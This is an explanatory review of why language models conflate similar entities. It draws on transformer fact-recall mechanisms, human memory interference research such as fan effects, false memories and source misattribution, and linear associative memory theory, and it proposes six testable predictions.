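# Interference Between Similar Concepts as a Source of Errors in Language Models

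## What it means for a model to mix up similar things

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. During training it learns facts about people, places and works, and it can answer questions about them without looking anything up. Some of its wrong answers are nonsense, but others are conflations, which attach a real fact about one entity to another or join facts about two entities into one description. For example, the model may give a person the birthplace, prize or book of somebody similar. Psychologists have studied comparable errors in human memory for about a century. They use the term interference when someone fails to recall an item, or recalls the wrong one, because another item resembles it or shares its cue. The item recalled instead of the right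 one is called the competitor.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used the model Gemini to write questions likely to cause this error. One describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten, who is correct, and Albert Einstein. Einstein sounds right because he too was a theoretical physicist who taught, gave the Gibbs Lecture and belonged to the Royal Society, and only the clause about the Nobel Prize rules him out.

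### Parametric and in-context memory

A model can get a fact from two places. Parametric memory is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context memory is what it can retrieve from its current prompt.

Whether the deciding fact comes from the model's weights or from the prompt greatly affects how often models mix up similar people. Hu and colleagues put their 2,925 questions to eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, with web search off. When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, so the models had to recall the deciding fact, error rates ranged from 2.5% for one Gemini setting to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have improved its score. When the prompt also included both scientists' full profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight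 configurations made no errors. So the models can compare two similar people when given the facts, but they have trouble retrieving the right fact from their weights and applying it.

A model can still draw on its parametric memory when the prompt supplies the facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned short structured records into sentences, and some of the records contained deliberately false facts. In some of the errors, a model replaced the false fact with one that agreed better with its general knowledge.

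### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works as a position in a space of many dimensions. Dozens of layers then revise that list, and the version at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two parts. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe them, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within one position in the text, while attention moves information between positions. Both parts work by addition. Leaving out some normalisation, the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ is

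x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is what attention contributes and m what the MLP contributes.

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-J completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the correct answers depended on.

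- In the early and middle layers, the MLPs enrich the last token of the subject with things associated with it. For "Joe Montana", the hidden state in GPT-J pointed towards words like "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of such subject-related words by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
- Information about the relation ("is owned by") travels to the last position in the prompt, where the prediction takes shape.
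- In the later layers, attention at that last position reads the enriched subject and extracts the attribute that the question calls for. When the experimenters stopped the last position from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

When words were ranked by how strongly the subject's hidden state in GPT-2 promoted them, the correct attribute came about 1,000th on average, and attention had to lift it to the top during extraction. A competing attribute could plausibly be extracted instead, since another quarterback would have much the same associations. Superposition gives theorists a more general reason to expect overlap. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal.

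Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined the 1,209 GPT-2 prompts and judged that 510 probably relied on surface cues and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They then built cleaner sets of prompts and found that cutting attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, against 40% for guesses. Guesses depended more on the rest of the prompt. The 2023 figures therefore seem to average over recall and guessing.

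How much attention and the MLPs each contribute also varies by model family. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that in the Qwen-based ones, attention in the earliest layers contributes more than the MLPs do.

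Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers rather than right ones in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They classed an error as a failure of enrichment if the correct answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary while the MLPs were processing the subject, and as a failure of extraction if it did but the model still answered wrongly. Extraction failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J, and in these cases the subject often had a stronger tie to the wrong answer than to the right one. These failures are a natural place to look for interference, because the right answer was available but the model chose another. But that other answer may have been a different fact about the same subject, such as the city where a person worked. The study sorted errors by where the right answer was lost, so it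 doesn't show whether the wrong answer belonged to the same subject or a different one.

### Four errors that look alike

Ingrid Solberg and Astrid Solheim are two invented glaciologists. Solberg was born in Bergen and Solheim in Tromsø. If someone asks a model for Solberg's birthplace and it answers "Tromsø" because it mixed her up with Solheim, the error is an intrusion, which is a wrong answer that is the correct answer for a competitor.

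Merging two entities that share a name is a different failure. One John Williams composed the music for *Star Wars* and another plays classical guitar. In a hypothetical biography that merges them, the film composer records Bach's lute suites. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the simpler example of "Obama", which can mean Barack or Michelle depending on context. Unlike Solberg's full name, these names are ambiguous, and including a date of birth or a profession in the question may be enough to prevent the error.

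In a role swap, the model reverses who did what to whom within a single event. Suppose Solberg supervised Solheim's doctoral thesis, but the model's output has Solheim supervising Solberg's. The output has the right people and the right relationship, and it includes no details from a separate fact. This error can occur even if the two women are not similar.

The last of the four is the category guess, a wrong answer that is merely typical of its kind and comes from no particular competitor. Saynova and colleagues give the example of "Adam Doe was born in", which a model may complete with "London" because "was born in" and "London" so often occur together, whoever Adam Doe may be. Names can have the same effect, so that a Korean-sounding name draws the answer "South Korea". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies components that would produce such guesses: "relation heads", attention heads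 that read the relation in the prompt, largely disregard the subject, and promote many answers of the right type at once. (Preliminary results suggest that they are less indifferent to the subject in larger models.)

Whether a model guesses depends partly on whether it detects that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2's hidden states, some of which respond to known entities and others to unknown ones. The chat version normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" direction.

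### Telling an intrusion from a guess

A single answer of "Tromsø" does not show whether the model confused Solberg with Solheim. The model may give that answer for any Norwegian polar scientist whose birthplace it has not learned. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a comparison group of people who match Solberg in profession, nationality, period and fame but do not resemble Solheim. If interference is at work, Solheim's birthplace must appear more often among the wrong answers about Solberg than among the wrong answers about the comparison group.

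Here is the test with invented counts. A researcher assembles many pairs like Solberg and Solheim and collects 100 wrong answers about the targets. In 30 of them the answer is the competitor's true birthplace. Among wrong answers about the matched controls, those same birthplaces turn up 8% of the time. Guessing alone should therefore have produced about 8 of the 100, and the surplus is 22. The share of errors that interference caused is slightly larger than the surplus, because the remaining errors still contain guesses at the control rate. Writing s for that share,

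0.30 = s + 0.08 × (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 0.24.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for these numbers. If the true rate were 8%, the count in 100 independent errors would typically differ from 8 by less than 3. The test uses many pairs because 100 samples of one question would not be independent. If the controls had produced the competitors' birthplaces 29% of the time, the same 30 answers would not be evidence of interference, however striking each one looked.

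The result depends on how well the controls are matched. If Solberg and Solheim have Norwegian names and the controls have English ones, there will be a surplus of "Tromsø" answers simply because the name suggests Norway. The controls' true answers must also differ from the competitor's value, because otherwise giving that value for a control would not be an error. A surplus alone cannot rule out a merged name or a role swap, so the two members of each pair should have distinct names, and the question should not be about an event they both took part in.

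A two-option question cannot pass this test. In the study by Hu and colleagues, practically every error names the competitor because it is the only other option, and a coin toss would pick it half the time. The study therefore added two yes-or-no probes per question, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low-thinking setting answered both probes correctly for 76% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. Across the eight configurations, both probes were answered correctly in 36% to 80% of errors and incorrectly in at most 5.5%, whereas blind guessing would get both wrong a quarter of the time. These results are good evidence against plain ignorance, but weaker evidence that similarity caused the errors, because every pair came from the most similar 0.01% and there was no dissimilar group for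 comparison.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Theory can show that errors must follow from certain assumptions and how their rate should vary, but its value depends on those assumptions. Hu and colleagues prove that a model can choose a wrong answer if that answer's association was frequent enough in training. The simplest version of the proof, however, assumes that the prompt's wording favours neither candidate, which nearly guarantees that the more frequent association prevails. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which contradicts the crudest reading of the theory, that models favour the more famous one. The researchers conclude that errors depend on the association between a particular person and a particular attribute, which is much harder to count.

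Memory tests use methods from experimental psychology. The experimenter puts a list in the prompt, controls the similarity and order of its items, and compares the model's errors with those people make. These tests mostly examine in-context memory, and the same pattern may not hold for facts stored in the weights.

Researchers have to control what a model learns to establish that competing facts cause these errors. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on random strings in which two facts shared most of their wording but one occurred more often. They used the term "overshadowing" for cases where the frequent fact displaced the rare one. In the largest Pythia model, the rate of overshadowing rose from 63% to 93% as the imbalance rose from 10:1 to 100:1. Random strings carry no stereotypes, so a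 guess based on category, as in the London example, is unlikely to explain these results. But random strings are also very different from encyclopaedia text, and the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model trained on ordinary text will err.

Researchers can probe a trained model with knowledge editing, which changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact. If an edit to Solberg's birthplace also changes the model's answer about Solheim's, the two facts share some machinery, but that machinery may not have caused any mistake before the edit. A successful edit also does not show where the model stored the fact. Geva and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights far from its apparent location.

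Of these methods, only observing finished models gives direct evidence of how often mix-ups happen in systems people use, but it gives the weakest evidence about causes. The companies that make the leading models do not release their training text, so Hu and colleagues say they could not measure the relevant frequencies or identify an imbalance as the unique cause of any error.

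## What research on human memory predicts

In experiments on human memory, researchers can control what people learn, in what order and how well, which they can rarely do with a finished language model. Psychologists have used that control since the 1890s to find out when one memory interferes with another. John Bergström had people sort 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on them, then sort the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where the old piles had been. The delay almost disappeared when the second deck had different words or pictures, so fatigue could not explain it. According to MacLeod's *Interference Theory*, a history of the field, these appear to be the first experiments on interference in memory.

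### Two answers to the same cue

Later experimenters mostly used pairs of words. In the AB-AC design, people learn a list in which each cue, A, goes with a response, B, and then a second list in which the same cues go with new responses, C. For example, someone who has learned "candle–river" might then learn "candle–doctor". The experimenter later shows "candle" and asks for one of the two responses. A control group learns only the tested list, and the experimenter measures interference by how much better that group recalls it. Interference is retroactive if the new pairs disrupt recall of the old ones, and proactive if the old pairs disrupt recall of the new ones. *Interference and Forgetting* gives the example of a friend's maiden and married names, each of which can make the other harder to recall.

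Underwood notes in the encyclopaedia entry *Forgetting* that, under suitable conditions, learning a second list can reduce recall of the first to zero, and that people regularly produce items from the second list while trying to recall the first.

John McGeoch proposed in 1932 that the responses tied to a cue compete when the cue appears, so a rival can block the right one. Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin showed in 1940 that competition could not fully explain interference. When people learned two lists of words, more practice on the second list made their recall of the first worse, yet they made fewer intrusions, which are second-list words given by mistake. Melton and Irwin inferred that people also unlearn the first list while studying the second. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, reports that psychologists no longer accept the unlearning theory, but the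 finding still suggests that a count of intrusions may miss part of the harm from interference. Such a count may miss less in language models, which usually produce some answer where a person would leave a blank.

New material interferes more with memory for old material than the reverse at first, but after about 24 hours the two effects are equal. In an AB-AC experiment that Underwood published in 1948, people recalled the second list better than the first five hours after learning. After two days they recalled both lists equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list but no more of the first. Underwood proposed that learning the second list suppresses the first-list responses, which later recover and compete again.

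Some studies had found that people forgot only 20% of a memorised list in a day, while others, with similar materials and students, had found that they forgot nearly 80%. In his better-known paper of 1957, Underwood traced almost all of this difference to how many lists people had already learned in the laboratory. Those who had learned many forgot far more of the last one.

Wixted explains why this result may have little bearing on ordinary memory. Underwood and Bruce Ekstrand later found no proactive interference when people had spread their practice of the earlier material over four days, which is closer to how people learn outside a laboratory. Underwood and Leo Postman had also expected people to forget common three-letter words faster than other three-letter strings, because the words have more old associations that could interfere, but people forgot both at the same rate. Most facts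 appear in mentions scattered through a language model's training text, which resembles spaced practice more than cramming, so the list experiments may overstate how much old facts disrupt new ones in ordinary training.

### When similarity helps and when it harms

Wixted argues that most everyday forgetting has little to do with similarity and happens because forming any new memory disrupts recent ones that have not yet stabilized. *Interference and Forgetting* takes the opposite view, because making an unrelated activity more intense adds little or no forgetting, while making the two tasks more similar adds a lot.

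In 1920, Edward Robinson tested whether people forget more when they next do something similar. Fifteen people studied four-digit numbers for three minutes, then spent three minutes studying more numbers, multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, or reading prose. They recalled the original numbers considerably worse after studying more numbers than after any other activity. Similarity has the same effect when people have to remember things for only seconds. In experiments that Delos Wickens and colleagues began in 1963, people who have to remember three successive sets of three fruits do worse with each set. If the fourth set consists of animals, recall improves sharply.

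But similarity cannot always be harmful, because studying the same list again improves memory. According to the Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis, named after Robinson and Ernest Skaggs, people remember the original material best when the later material is nearly identical. The hypothesis also predicts that memory gets worse as similarity falls, reaches a low point at some intermediate level, and then partly recovers as the materials become unrelated. It does not identify which aspect of similarity produces this curve.

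Charles Osgood (1949), in *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning*, proposed that the answer lies in treating the cue and the response separately:

- If the cues differ but the response stays the same, learning one pair helps with the other, and it helps more the more alike the cues are.
- If the cue stays the same but the responses differ, the pairs interfere, and the interference is worse the less the responses have in common.
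- If both differ, interference grows as the cues become more alike.

The invented glaciologists Solberg and Solheim have similar names and careers, which serve as similar cues. Because one came from Bergen and the other from Tromsø, this similarity should cause errors in recalling their birthplaces. If both came from Bergen, learning about one should instead make the other's birthplace easier to recall. A researcher who averages over all similar pairs would combine these opposite effects and might find no effect at all.

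Osgood's scheme has held up well enough that later theorists expected models of memory to reproduce it. MacLeod describes a 1988 model by Ger-Jan Mensink and Jeroen Raaijmakers that does so. In it, memories compete for a cue and the mental context drifts over time, so the cue becomes less useful for picking out the right memory. Measuring similarity is a harder problem, and by 1927 Robinson doubted that anyone could do it well enough to study its effect properly.

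### How many facts a cue can carry

In the AB-AC design each cue has two responses, but a famous person has hundreds of facts attached. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes an experiment, first published in 1974, that varied the number of facts attached to a concept, called the fan. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences. They practised until they could list every location for a person and every person for a location without error. They then saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to say whether they had studied each one. The unstudied sentences recombined people and locations from the studied ones, for instance putting the doctor from one sentence in the park from another.

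Response times rose with the fan of the person and with the fan of the location. The averages by location were:

| Facts about the location | Time to accept a studied sentence | Time to reject a recombined one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.169 s | 1.227 s |
| 2 | 1.196 s | 1.299 s |
| 3 | 1.248 s | 1.399 s |

Anderson's explanation is that a cue has a limited amount of activation to pass on and divides it among its facts. The more facts there are, the less each receives and the longer it takes to reach the level needed for recognition. ACT-R, a later theory of cognition that grew out of this work, makes the idea exact. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, who ran similar tests on language models, give its formula for the strength of the link from a cue j to a fact i:

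S(j, i) = S − ln(fan of j)

Here S is the greatest strength a link can have and ln is the natural logarithm. For the three fans below, the formula gives:

- fan 1: S − ln 1 = S
- fan 2: S − ln 2 ≈ S − 0.69
- fan 10: S − ln 10 ≈ S − 2.30

Each doubling of the fan costs the same 0.69, so the second fact does much more damage than the tenth, which lowers the strength by only about 0.11. The activation of the fact itself is

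A(i) = B(i) + Σ W(j) × S(j, i)

where B(i) is the fact's own base level of activation and the weights W(j) divide a fixed amount of attention equally among the cues. Suppose that the total is 1 and that "lawyer" and "park" are the only cues. If each has a fan of 2, the fact loses 0.69. If the lawyer has a fan of 10 and the park a fan of 1, it loses half of 2.30, or 1.15. A distinctive second cue therefore makes up for part of the crowding on the first.

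The formula treats all the facts about a cue as equally well learned. In another experiment Anderson had people study some facts three times as often as others. One farmer had four facts, which people met three times, once, once and once in each block of the experiment. The frequent fact accounted for three of the six encounters, as did each of a lawyer's two facts, which people met three times apiece. People recognised the farmer's frequent fact about as fast as the lawyer's facts, even though the farmer had twice the fan. They were much slower on the farmer's rare facts. A natural extension of the formula replaces 1/fan with p, the fact's share of all encounters with that cue:

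S(j, i) = S + ln p

The farmer's frequent fact has p = 1/2 and loses 0.69, the same as a fact with a fan of 2. A rare one has p = 1/6 and loses 1.79. The number of facts and their relative strength both affect p, so an experiment has to vary them separately to tell which one causes an error.

Experts are not the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject, as they would be if every new fact slowed recall of all the others. Anderson found that people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, though they presumably knew more about Kennedy. Practice explains part of this. When people saw the same sentences 600 times over five weeks, the times for high-fan and low-fan sentences fell towards the same limit of 0.36 seconds. Comparing famous and obscure people is therefore a poor test of crowding, because participants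 know more facts about the famous ones and have also had more practice recalling them.

The fan effect also depends on the test questions. Lynne Reder and Anderson had people learn facts that formed a theme, such as several about a doctor's train journey. When the false test sentences were unrelated to the theme, such as one about the doctor putting soap in a washer, the number of facts learned had no effect on response times. The fan effect returned strongly when the false sentences fitted the theme but belonged to another person, such as "The doctor got on the train" when somebody else had done so. With unrelated false sentences, people could judge whether a sentence was plausible without retrieving the particular fact. A benchmark with far-fetched wrong options could fail to detect interference in a model for the same reason.

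Error rates in the original experiment were low, and Anderson attributed the errors to haste. Cao and colleagues cite later work in which a larger fan made accuracy rise more slowly but did not change the level it finally reached, and an older data set in which a larger fan also lowered that level. Predicting more errors in models therefore requires the extra assumption that competition which slows people down will make models less accurate.

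### Accepting what was never there

People in the fan experiments almost always rejected false sentences in the end, but other experiments get people to accept false items with confidence. James Deese published a method for this in 1959, but few people noticed it until *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) revived it. In this method, now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure, people hear a list of words such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", which are all associated with a word missing from the list, "sleep". They then write down the words they remember.

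In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. They wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as words from the middle of a list, although the instructions told them not to guess. All other wrong words together turned up on only 14% of lists. In a later recognition test they claimed to have heard

- 86% of the words that were on the lists,
- 84% of the missing words,
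- 21% of weakly related words,
- 2% of unrelated words.

Participants were sure they had heard the missing word 58% of the time. In a second experiment with 15-word lists, false recall rose to 55%. After recalling a list, people accepted the missing word 81% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they said they remembered hearing it rather than just knowing it had been there. When they had not heard the related list, they accepted the same words only 16% of the time, so the list must have caused most of these errors.

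The strength of the effect depends on the direction of the association. Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between how often a list produced the false memory and how readily its words brought the missing word to mind. A list built around "butterfly" produced no false recall, and its words do not bring "butterfly" to mind even though "butterfly" brings them to mind. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott) reports large differences in how often 36 lists produced false memories, though all were built to do so. If models behave the same way, confusion between two entities may also run mainly in one direction, and a symmetrical measure of similarity would predict it badly.

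DRM errors still differ from conflations because "sleep" is not the right answer to a rival question, and nobody has moved a detail from one remembered event to another. Memory conjunction errors are closer to conflations. Mark Reinitz and colleagues (1992), in *Memory-Conjunction Errors*, showed people items such as drawings of faces and later tested them on new items made from parts of the studied ones, such as the eyes of one face with the mouth of another. People were more likely to say they had seen a recombined item than one that was partly new. In a later study by the same group, people who had to do a second task while studying the faces accepted recombined faces about as often as the originals, as if they had stored the features but not which features went together.

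An experiment by David King and Anderson suggests that a shared element makes such recombinations harder to reject. People learned pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", and then judged whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. "Touched" and "lawyer" came from different sentences, but both sentences were about the doctor. People rejected such pairs more slowly, and wrongly accepted them more often, than pairs taken from sentences with different subjects.

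People can miss a false combination even when they know the right fact. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. They made this error even when they read the question aloud, so they were not simply skipping the name. People do notice the wrong name if the question says Nixon. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water, and that similarity seems to be enough to mislead a reader who is focused on the number of animals. The error is a failure to check the question rather than to recall the fact, since people who make it can usually say who built the Ark.

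### Remembering the content but not the source

People can also recall a detail correctly but attribute it to the wrong source, an error called source misattribution. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account in *Source Monitoring* (1993). *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as saying that people work out where a memory came from by examining its qualities. These include what they saw or heard, where and when it happened, how it felt, and any trace of the mental effort that produced it. A memory with many visual details probably comes from something the person saw. When two sources leave similar traces, people rely on how familiar or fluent the memory feels, and they make more mistakes.

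Zindulka and colleagues tested this on writing. They had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they asked where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both. People did better when they had used the chatbot for both steps, but still worse than when they had worked alone.

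Research on eyewitnesses shows that people can misattribute a detail without losing the original memory. In a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people saw slides of a car at a road sign and then answered questions, one of which mentioned the wrong sign. When later asked to choose between the two signs, they picked the wrong one more often than people whose questions had not mentioned it. Loftus concluded that the question had altered their memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza had misled people choose between the original item and one that nobody had mentioned, and found their memory for the original unharmed. MacLeod interprets the earlier result as confusion between two stored memories.

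If people still have both memories, asking them where each one came from should reduce errors. Lindsay and Johnson (1989), in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, showed people a picture and then gave them a description that mentioned objects not in it. On an ordinary yes-or-no test, people often reported seeing the suggested objects. When the test instead asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, the effect of the misleading text disappeared. In later experiments by other researchers, such a test did not always remove the errors. Still, the people in Lindsay and Johnson's study evidently knew more about the source than they used when answering yes or no.

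Cues that narrow the search can have a similar effect. John Gardiner and colleagues (1972) gave people three sets of outdoor games to remember and then a set of indoor games. People who did not notice the change recalled the fourth set poorly. Telling them about it at the test, after they had studied the games, improved their recall.

Retrieval can also create the confusion. In *Flexible Retrieval* (2017), Alexis Carpenter and Daniel Schacter showed people everyday scenes in which, for example, a man and a boy appear in different rooms with the same toy. People then had to infer that the man and the boy were connected. Those who made the link correctly were more likely to attribute background details, such as the colour of a sofa, to the wrong scene. This happened in four experiments, but only when people were asked about the details after the inference test. The errors therefore came from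 bringing the two scenes together to answer a question, not just from seeing similar scenes.

### Six predictions for language models

If language models are prone to the same kinds of interference as people, six predictions should hold. If one fails, that part of the human research is a poor guide to when models confuse similar concepts, though they may still do so.

1. *Similarity.* Intrusions come from similar entities. For questions about Solberg, a similar person's answer should turn up more often than the answer of an equally famous but dissimilar person, even after the researcher subtracts the rate of category guesses. The effect should be absent, or turn into help, when the two people share the same answer. The prediction fails if dissimilar competitors intrude just as often.

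2. *Crowding.* Errors rise with the fan. If a model learns more facts about Solberg while its exposure to her birthplace stays constant, it should become worse at recalling the birthplace, or at least give the right answer a lower probability. The prediction fails if neither measure gets worse as the facts accumulate.

3. *Strength.* The better-learned competitor wins. When two facts compete for a cue, most errors should replace the less practised fact with the more practised one, and the direction should reverse if the researcher swaps the amounts of practice. It would count against the prediction if the swap made no difference.

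4. *Order.* Old and new material interfere unequally. Immediately after a model learns two sets of competing facts one after the other, the newer set should do more damage to the older than the reverse. Equal damage in both directions, with both sets equally well learned, would refute this. The later recovery of old memories in people has no obvious counterpart in a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

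5. *Recombination.* Familiar parts in a false pairing are accepted. A model should more often endorse a false statement that joins two things it has learned separately than one in which either part is new to it, and more often still if the two parts share an associate. If it rejects all of these equally well, the prediction is wrong.

6. *Source loss.* Content survives when its origin is lost, and source cues help. A model should often be able to reproduce a detail while attributing it to the wrong person, document or speaker, and it should make fewer such errors when the question asks where the detail came from. Two results would count against this: the model loses the content whenever it loses the source, or asking for the source makes no difference. The cue must not contain the answer, since otherwise any improvement could come from reading the prompt.

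## Why stored facts overlap: the theory

A network that stores thousands of facts in the same weights can confuse them, for reasons that can be derived on paper. The simplest case is a linear associative memory, which leaves out most of what happens in a transformer but still produces intrusions.

### Adding facts into one matrix

In this memory, each fact is a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers. The key k represents the question, such as where Ingrid Solberg was born, and the value v represents the answer, Bergen. Multiplying every number in v by every number in k gives a grid of numbers, or matrix, written v kᵀ, which turns k back into v. Adding the grids for all the facts gives a single matrix

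W = Σ nᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

where nᵢ is the number of times fact i occurred. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this kind of sum to work by Kohonen in 1972.

To ask question t, one multiplies W by the key k_t. If all the keys have length 1, the result is

W k_t = n_t v_t + Σ nᵢ (kᵢ · k_t) vᵢ, summing over every i except t.

The first term is the right answer. The second term, which engineers call cross-talk, contains every other stored answer, each weighted by how often its fact occurred and by the overlap kᵢ · k_t, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones. The memory returns the value that scores highest against the two terms combined.

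Suppose that Solberg's birthplace occurred once in the training text and Astrid Solheim's occurred 10 times, that their keys have an overlap of 0.2, and that the values for the two cities are perpendicular. A question about Solberg then gives these scores:

- Bergen: 1 × 1 = 1
- Tromsø: 10 × 0.2 = 2

The memory returns "Tromsø" even though it also stores the right fact. A competing answer is returned whenever its count times the overlap exceeds the target's count, so with counts of 10 and 1, any overlap above 0.1 is enough. A question about Solheim still gets the right answer, because Tromsø scores 10 and Bergen only 0.2. The confusion therefore runs in one direction, even though the overlap is the same both ways. If Solheim had also come from Bergen, her fact would have raised the right answer's score from 1 to 3, as we would expect from Osgood's scheme for human learning.

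Weak competitors can also combine. Five glaciologists from Tromsø, each mentioned once with an overlap of 0.25, give Tromsø a score of 1.25, which is higher than Bergen's, though none of them could outscore Bergen alone. This error falls between an intrusion and a category guess, since it comes from particular stored facts but from no single competitor. An experiment designed to find one competitor per target could miss it.

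### What further training can remove

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that a sum of this kind is what a network gets from one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. Further training can do better. Suppose that it makes the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ nᵢ |W kᵢ − vᵢ|²

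If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, some W makes every term zero. For two keys with overlap c, that matrix is

W = v₁ d₁ᵀ + v₂ d₂ᵀ

with d₁ = (k₁ − c k₂) / (1 − c²) and d₂ = (k₂ − c k₁) / (1 − c²).

Here d₁ · k₁ = 1 and d₁ · k₂ = 0, while d₂ · k₁ = 0 and d₂ · k₂ = 1. Solberg's key now returns only Bergen. The counts nᵢ have no effect because every error is zero, which leaves no trade-off between frequent and rare facts.

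Recall is still fragile if the keys are nearly parallel. A model's hidden state for "Solberg" changes somewhat with the surrounding text, so the query rarely matches the stored key exactly. A query halfway between the two keys returns Bergen and Tromsø in equal parts. For keys with overlap c, the distance from either key to that midpoint is √((1 − c)/2) times the key's length. This is 0.63 for an overlap of 0.2 but only 0.07 for an overlap of 0.99, where a 7% disturbance toward the other key is enough to produce a tie.

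Nearly parallel keys also take longer to separate. If gradient descent starts from W = 0 and both facts are equally common, the error in the sum of the two answers shrinks as e^(−(1+c)t), where t is training time and c is the overlap, and the error in their difference shrinks as e^(−(1−c)t). When c = 0.99, the network learns the difference 199 times more slowly than the sum. For much of training, it outputs the same blend of Bergen and Tromsø for both women. Rarely mentioned facts may never get past this stage.

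A space of d dimensions can have at most d linearly independent keys, so a network that stores more than d facts cannot remove all cross-talk. For a plain sum with random keys, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) also puts the limit for reliable recall at about d facts. But a language model only has to rank the right answer first, not reproduce its vector exactly. Nichani and colleagues proved that this weaker requirement raises the capacity to nearly d² facts.

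*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives the exact limit on how many facts the best possible W can store. For large d, this number p satisfies p ln p = d²/2, which gives about 46,000 facts for d = 1,000. The best W raises each correct score only just above the highest score a wrong answer would reach by chance, so a memory near its limit has little margin if the query is slightly off. These results assume random keys, but the keys for two Norwegian glaciologists should resemble each other.

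### Random overlap and related overlap

One reason for keys to overlap is a shortage of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

W here gives each feature a direction, b is a constant that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active:

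- When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When each was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31, so one active feature looks like weak activity in its two neighbours. A slightly negative b removes these small signals. The method works while few features are active at once, which is much more likely when features are rare. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, two unrelated features that each occur in 1% of texts occur together in only 0.01%.

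Elhage and colleagues then made some of the features always occur together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise put them side by side. With even less room, they stored only the shared component of two such features, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, where ReLU can filter out the overlap.

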